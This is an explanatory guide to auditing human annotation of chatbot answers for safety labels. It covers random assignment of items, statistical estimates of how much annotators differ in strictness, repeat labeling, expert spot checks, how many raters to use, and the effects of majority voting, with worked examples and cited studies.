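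## How to audit a labeling or grading operation

A developer can measure how much its labels depend on its annotators without training any models. The audit below is a design assembled from the methods of courts, patent offices, hospitals and test makers. It isn't established practice, and there is no public sign that any labeling company runs all of it. The closest official guidance is for American agencies that decide claims, such as applications for disability benefits. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* recommends combining peer review, random samples and targeted checks. (ACUS, the Administrative Conference of the United States, advises federal agencies on procedure.)

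| Step | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Deal items at random within each queue and log who got what | Can anyone compare the annotators fairly? |
| Check that the annotators' items look alike | Did the random dealing work? |
| Compare flag rates within each queue and period | How much do annotators differ in strictness? |
| Have different people label a random share twice | How often does the label depend on who gave it? |
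| Return some items to the same person | How much of the disagreement is slips? |
| Have experts check flagged and passed items | Which labels conflict with the policy? |

Suppose 20 annotators share a queue of 8,000 chatbot answers, and each labels 400 of them in a month.

### Dealing out the items

As each answer arrives, a program should assign it individually to one of the queue's annotators at random. If the program hands out batches of similar answers, an annotator's flag rate will depend on which few batches they happened to get, much as a Miami-Dade judge's release rate depended on whom the police had arrested that weekend.

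The program should log the annotator, queue and time as soon as it assigns an answer, rather than waiting for the label. Suppose Ben receives 400 answers, skips 40 and flags 60 of the other 360. He flagged 16.7 percent of the answers he labeled, but if he had labeled all 400, his flag rate could have been anywhere from 15 to 25 percent. An auditor who has only the finished labels can't calculate that range, because the skipped answers are missing.

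Records can also be lost. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023) reports that the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over American veterans' benefits, published an accuracy rate but had no written procedure for calculating it. For two of the four years that government auditors examined, the Board could no longer produce the original error counts.

A company that needs specialists can still assign each item at random among the people qualified to judge it, such as the Burmese readers. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues compare patent examiners within a year because they assume that a specialist unit's staff changes slowly. A labeling team with high turnover would need shorter periods. If only one person handles a topic, the company has to send a random share of that person's items to someone else who can judge them. If senior staff normally get the hard items, the company can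 exempt a random 5 percent of all items from this sorting and assign them at random across all staff.

Next, the auditor runs balance tests, which check whether the items given to different annotators are similar in traits such as length, language, source and the score from an automatic filter. Suppose the filter rates 30 percent of the answers as risky and each annotator receives 400 answers. The share of risky answers will then vary between annotators by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. An observed standard deviation of 2.5 points would be unremarkable, but 6 points would mean that the random assignment had failed. An auditor who tests 20 traits at the 5 percent level should expect about one false alarm.

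### Comparing flag rates

Annotators with identical standards will still have different flag rates, because they see different answers. If the average flag rate is $p$ and each annotator labels $n$ items, chance gives their rates a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The auditor can subtract this from the observed variance $s^2$ to estimate the true spread, meaning the standard deviation of the rates the annotators would have if they labeled endless items:

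$$\sigma=\sqrt{s^2-\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If each annotator labels 400 items and flags about 20 percent of them, each annotator's flag rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. An observed standard deviation of 5 points across annotators then implies a true standard deviation of $\sqrt{25-4}$, or about 4.6 points. With only 20 annotators, the 95 percent confidence interval for this estimate runs from about 3 to 7 points.

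With 50 items each, chance alone produces a spread of 5.7 points, so an observed spread of 5 would not be evidence that the annotators differ. Among 20 people with identical standards, the highest flag rate would typically be about 31 percent and the lowest about 10. A manager who saw those two figures might retrain both people unnecessarily.

The auditor should also allow for chance when judging one annotator. If the true spread is 4.6 points and someone flags 30 percent of 400 items, the best estimate of their long-run rate is about 28 percent. If the same 30 percent comes from only 50 items, the estimate is about 24 percent, much closer to the team's average.

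Flag rates from different periods aren't comparable, because the content and the annotators change. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which is about scoring tests, warns that a rater's severity can drift and needs monitoring. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked whether they found uses of a rhetorical device in research papers annoying. For recent papers, one annotator marked 5.6 percent of uses as annoying in the first batch and 10.0 percent in a second batch, labeled on a different day. Because the items came in random order, the drift affected all groups of papers about equally, so comparisons between groups were more reliable than the absolute rates.

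If the whole team's standards shift in the same direction, comparing its members with each other won't reveal the shift. To detect it, the developer has to give the team old items to grade again.

### Labeling some items twice

Flag rates give only a minimum for how often two annotators would disagree about the same item. To measure disagreement directly, the developer sends a random 5 percent of the answers to a second annotator and another random 5 percent back to the person who first labeled them. In the example, this adds 800 labels, or 10 percent, for a total of 8,800. If all 20 annotators labeled everything, the developer would need 160,000 labels.

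Suppose different annotators disagree on 72 of their 400 shared answers (18 percent), while people change their own label on 32 of 400 (8 percent). Write $p_i$ for the probability that annotator $i$ would flag a given answer on a fresh reading. The chance that annotators $i$ and $k$ disagree about it is

$$p_i(1-p_k)+p_k(1-p_i)=\big[p_i(1-p_i)+p_k(1-p_k)\big]+(p_i-p_k)^2.$$

The bracketed term is the average chance that each annotator would contradict themselves. So about 8 of the 18 points would remain even if everyone had the same views, and the other 10 come from lasting differences between people. The published DICES analyses can't separate these two sources.

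People who remember their first answer will look too consistent, so the developer should hide the repeats among new items and wait a few weeks. Annotators may change their standards in the meantime, but the direction of the label changes helps to reveal this. If 16 labels change from "safe" to "harmful" and 16 change the other way, the changes are probably slips. If 26 change to "harmful" and 6 to "safe", the team has probably become stricter. In the study of rhetoric, the two annotators kept their labels on 61 and 67 of 80 hidden repeats. The one who had drifted changed two labels to "annoying" and none from "annoying" to something else. This fits the drift, but two changes are too few to confirm it.

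Slips can account for a large share of disagreement. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence and later relabeled some of the same material. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.32 between different people and 0.44 between one person's two rounds. Disagreement was therefore roughly 68 percent of what chance would produce between different people, and 56 percent between one person's two rounds. By this rough calculation, about four fifths of the disagreement between people would have appeared with a single person. However, the annotators were learning the task, so some of the changes were probably improvements rather than slips.

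Toxic text may be easier to label consistently. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found that annotators gave similar labels to similar samples 86 to 91 percent of the time on average, but the annotators were five members of the research team.

Comparing labels only with the consensus can hide unreliable annotators. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 500 items on which four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another and explained why. Two months later, the same annotators judged everyone's labels and explanations without knowing whose they were. When an error was defined as a departure from the consensus, error rates varied more between items than between annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in the statistical model. When it was defined as an annotator later rejecting their own label, error rates varied far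 more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). The 1.19 estimate is imprecise because there were only four annotators, but some of them clearly rejected their own labels much more often than others.

### Checking labels with experts

The experts should check random samples of both flagged and passed answers, without seeing the annotators' labels. Yang and colleagues warn that auditors' judgment varies too, so two experts should check each answer independently. Suppose they get these results:

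| | Flagged answers | Passed answers |
|---|---|---|
| In the queue | 1,600 | 6,400 |
| Checked by two experts | 200 | 400 |
| Both experts contradict the annotator | 20 | 12 |
| The experts disagree with each other | 24 | 20 |
| Estimated clear errors in the queue | 160 | 192 |
| Estimated contested answers in the queue | 192 | 320 |

The annotators were clearly wrong on about 352 of the 8,000 answers, or 4.4 percent. Another 6.4 percent are contested. The error rate is 4.4 percent if either label is acceptable for those, and 10.8 percent if the annotators got all of them wrong. The developer should publish both figures and ask the experts to discuss the contested answers, because some will be contested due to one expert's mistake and others due to a gap in the policy.

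An auditor who checked only flagged answers would find none of the misses, which are more than half of the clear errors. The estimate of 192 misses is based on 12 answers and has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 110 to 330, so the sample of passed answers should be larger than the sample of flagged ones.

With 600 checks spread over 20 annotators, each person gets only about 30, which is too few to grade individuals. If an annotator's flag rate or self-consistency looks odd, the experts can check more of that person's work. But they should leave these extra checks out of the estimates for the whole queue, because the extra checks aren't a random sample.

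An audit can also report high accuracy because it counts only clear errors. The Board of Veterans' Appeals has staff attorneys check about 300 randomly chosen draft decisions a month. Curda reports that they look only for errors they consider "undebatable", and that a majority of the reviewing team must agree on an error before a judge hears about it. The Board put its accuracy in one category of appeals at 87.5 percent, while the court above it sent back, wholly or partly, more than 80 percent of the decisions that veterans appealed. The two figures don't contradict each other, because appealed decisions aren't typical and the court mostly objected to inadequate explanations. But the Board's accuracy figure is weak evidence of how well it handles debatable cases.

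The Board's reviews also seem to have changed little. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used the random selection of drafts as an experiment covering nearly 600,000 cases. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court sent cases back. The researchers attribute this to a conflict between meeting the Board's accuracy target and correcting errors. A developer can avoid that conflict by not judging its audit team by the accuracy rate the team reports.

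Experts can check an LLM grader in the same way, but agreement with imperfect labels can be misleading. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) describes reference labels that are wrong on 10 percent of items. A perfect grader agrees with them 90 percent of the time. A grader that repeats all of their mistakes and gets another 10 percent of items wrong also agrees with them 90 percent of the time, but it is right only 80 percent of the time. Before switching to a new version of a grader, a red team should also run it on a fixed set of old responses to see whether it is stricter or more lenient than the current version.

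### How many people and how many items

Suppose the developer wants to report a single flag rate or attack success rate. If $J$ annotators give one label each to a total of $n$ items, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{J}}.$$

With a flag rate of 20 percent and a true spread of 4.6 points between annotators, 4,000 labels from three annotators give a standard error of 2.7 points, while 1,000 labels from 20 annotators give 1.6 points. Labeling more items reduces only the sampling error, so a small team's strictness still affects the result however many items it labels.

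*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters when comparing two models. It used the 350 DICES conversations, 107,620 social media comments rated by 17,280 people (Toxicity), and 4,554 items that 4,309 people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness (D3code).

The researchers repeatedly drew random items and raters from each dataset and simulated two models. Both answered the way people do, but the researchers randomly altered 30 percent of the second model's answers. They then looked for the smallest number of labels at which a statistical test could tell the models apart. One version used new raters for every item, and the other kept the same raters across items, as happens in real projects. The table gives the number of labels needed, with the best number of raters per item in parentheses.

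| Data and raters | Comparing majority votes | Comparing the full range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, new raters for each item | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (40) |
| DICES, same raters throughout | 5,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| Toxicity, new raters for each item | 500 (1) | 500 (9) |
| Toxicity, same raters for each batch of 20 | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) |

Toxicity needed two to five times as many labels when the raters stayed the same. The number needed for DICES didn't change, partly because the researchers tried only a few widely spaced totals, but the same number of labels gave weaker evidence.

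The study advises makers of evaluation datasets to consider using more raters per item than the usual three to five, but it recommends no single number. Across eight ways of comparing the models, the best number ranged from 40 to 100 for DICES with the same raters throughout, and from 1 to 40 for Toxicity in batches.

The highest of these numbers would be a poor guide for a red team. A thousand labels at 100 per item cover only ten conversations. That was enough in the simulation because the altered answers were spread across all topics. A real model might fail only on questions about poisons, and ten conversations might include no such questions.

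Earlier studies also disagree about whether to spread a fixed number of ratings over more items or collect more ratings per item. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for every dataset on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. But they treated the ratings of different items as unrelated. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 ratings per item could make results more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), by contrast, found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

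Much of this conflict comes from asking different questions. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) explains that more items usually help when the goal is to match the majority, and more raters help when the goal is to capture the range of opinion.

Where the average opinion about each item matters, a small pilot can suggest how many raters to use. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by language models, starts from the correlation $\rho$ between two people's ratings of the same drawing. For the average of $k$ ratings to have a reliability of 0.75, it needs

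$$k\ge\frac{3(1-\rho)}{\rho}.$$

In the example queue, the second labels imply a correlation of about 0.44, so four annotators per answer would be enough. Using DICES's alpha of 0.24 as a rough stand-in for $\rho$ raises that number to ten. A developer could therefore collect one label for most items, dividing them among as many annotators as possible, and ten labels for a few hundred items chosen at random.

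### What majority voting does

Developers who buy three labels per item usually keep the majority's choice. If 40 percent of the annotators in a pool would flag an item, the chance that at least two out of three flag it is

$$3(0.4)^2(0.6)+(0.4)^3=0.352.$$

Majority voting can't remove leniency that the members of a pool share. Suppose each annotator in a lenient pool independently has a 40 percent chance of flagging an item. A majority of three flags it 35 percent of the time. With 101 annotators, the chance falls to about 2 percent. If each annotator in a stricter pool would flag the same item 60 percent of the time, a majority of three from that pool flags it 65 percent of the time, so voting with three annotators widens the gap between the pools from 20 points to 30.

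Voting does remove slips. The table shows how many of 1,000 invented items end up flagged:

| Items | One annotator | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that 90% would flag | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| 200 that 40% would flag | 80 | 70 | 63 |
| 700 that 2% would flag | 14 | 1 | 0 |

Most of the stray flags on clearly safe items disappear, and the pool catches more of the clearly harmful ones. But the final labels no longer show that 40 percent of the pool objected to the items in the middle row.

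Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a filter against each person's label separately and averaging the results. Suppose one filter misses an item that 90 percent of people would flag, and another misses an item that 60 percent would flag. Each has made one error if scored against majority labels. Under the recommended method, the first filter would match 10 percent of people's labels on the item it missed, and the second would match 40 percent.

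They make an exception for questions with a known true answer, such as whether a biopsy found cancer, and say the developer should use that answer. They also prove that no panel size reliably gives the right score when a true answer exists but nobody knows it, and an obvious mistake is no worse than a borderline one. Such cases are probably rare in safety work, since passing a plain threat is usually worse than passing an ambiguous joke.

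### Matching the remedy to the cause

The results of the audit can point to different remedies:

| What the audit finds | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators and experts split on the same kind of item | The policy has a gap | Write a clearer rule |
| A few annotators contradict both experts on the same kind of item | They misunderstand a rule | Train them |
| Some people flag more of almost everything | They draw the line in different places | Tell them how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, or correct for severity |
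| People often change their own labels, in both directions | Slips | Collect several labels per item |
| People keep disagreeing under a clear rule, and rarely change their labels | Different values | Decide whose view counts, or report a range |

The US Social Security Administration has used "heat maps" of its judges' errors. According to Curda, the maps showed whether many judges made a particular error or one judge kept repeating it, in which case that judge could get direct feedback. In a labeling team, an even split over whether to flag quoted slurs would point to a gap in the policy, but if only one annotator out of 20 flags them, that annotator may have missed a rule.

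Training can change a whole team's strictness as well as its consistency. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, randomly assigned half of a Seattle-area health department's food inspectors to visit restaurants and other establishments in pairs for four months. The two inspectors recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60 percent of the time, but that figure probably includes any difference in a long inspection, so it isn't comparable to disagreement on a single yes-or-no label. Weekly training sessions covered the rules that caused trouble.

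When the trained inspectors worked alone, they recorded 17 to 19 percent more violations than the others, and they seemed to vary less. Stanford Lawyer reports that the increase came from inspectors who had rarely cited violations before. This was an improvement if those inspectors had been missing real hazards, but the violation counts can't show whether they had. A developer who trains annotators this way should have experts check samples of flagged and passed items before and after the training.

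A statistical correction for severity works best on scores. Suppose two strict annotators, each with a severity of +1 on the Rasch scale, disagree about whether to flag one answer, and two lenient annotators, each at −1, disagree about another. Each answer gets one flag, but a Rasch model estimates that an average annotator would flag the first 27 percent of the time and the second 73 percent, though two labels leave a lot of uncertainty. *VetScore* (2026) uses a model of this kind to combine ratings of the potential harm from claims in veterinary advice.

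Sachdeva and Boudol stress that in Rasch measurement the data have to fit the model. A developer should check this before correcting for leniency, because a single leniency score per annotator can't describe someone who is strict on some topics and lenient on others. Neither this correction nor voting removes leniency that the annotators share.

When annotators disagree because their values differ, the developer can report a range of flag rates. For example, if the average flag rate is 20 percent and the true spread is 4.6 points, about four fifths of annotators would have flag rates between 14 and 26 percent. A red team could report its attack success rate as a range too, so readers can see how much it depends on the choice of graders.

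Annotators who know an auditor is comparing their flag rates may start to aim for the average, and forcing equal rates on people with unequal skill can make the labels worse. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labeling, notes that higher agreement can mean either less arbitrary variation or the loss of meaningful differences. A developer can reduce the pressure to match the average by keeping flag rates out of performance reviews and giving feedback on specific items, citing the rule that applies to each.

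When government auditors recommended that the Board of Veterans' Appeals study consistency between its judges, Board officials raised the related objection that judges must be free from pressure. The auditors replied that some variation is normal, but a large difference could reveal a misunderstanding of the law. Annotators don't have judges' independence, but they too may have good reasons for differing from their colleagues. The developer should ask for those reasons before correcting anyone.

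To test a remedy, the developer can copy the food inspection trial and give a new rule or training to a randomly chosen half of the annotators. Several annotators from each half should then label some of the same new items, so that the developer can compare disagreement within the two halves. If the remedy also makes annotators more lenient, the experts' checks of passed items should show whether those annotators are missing more harm.
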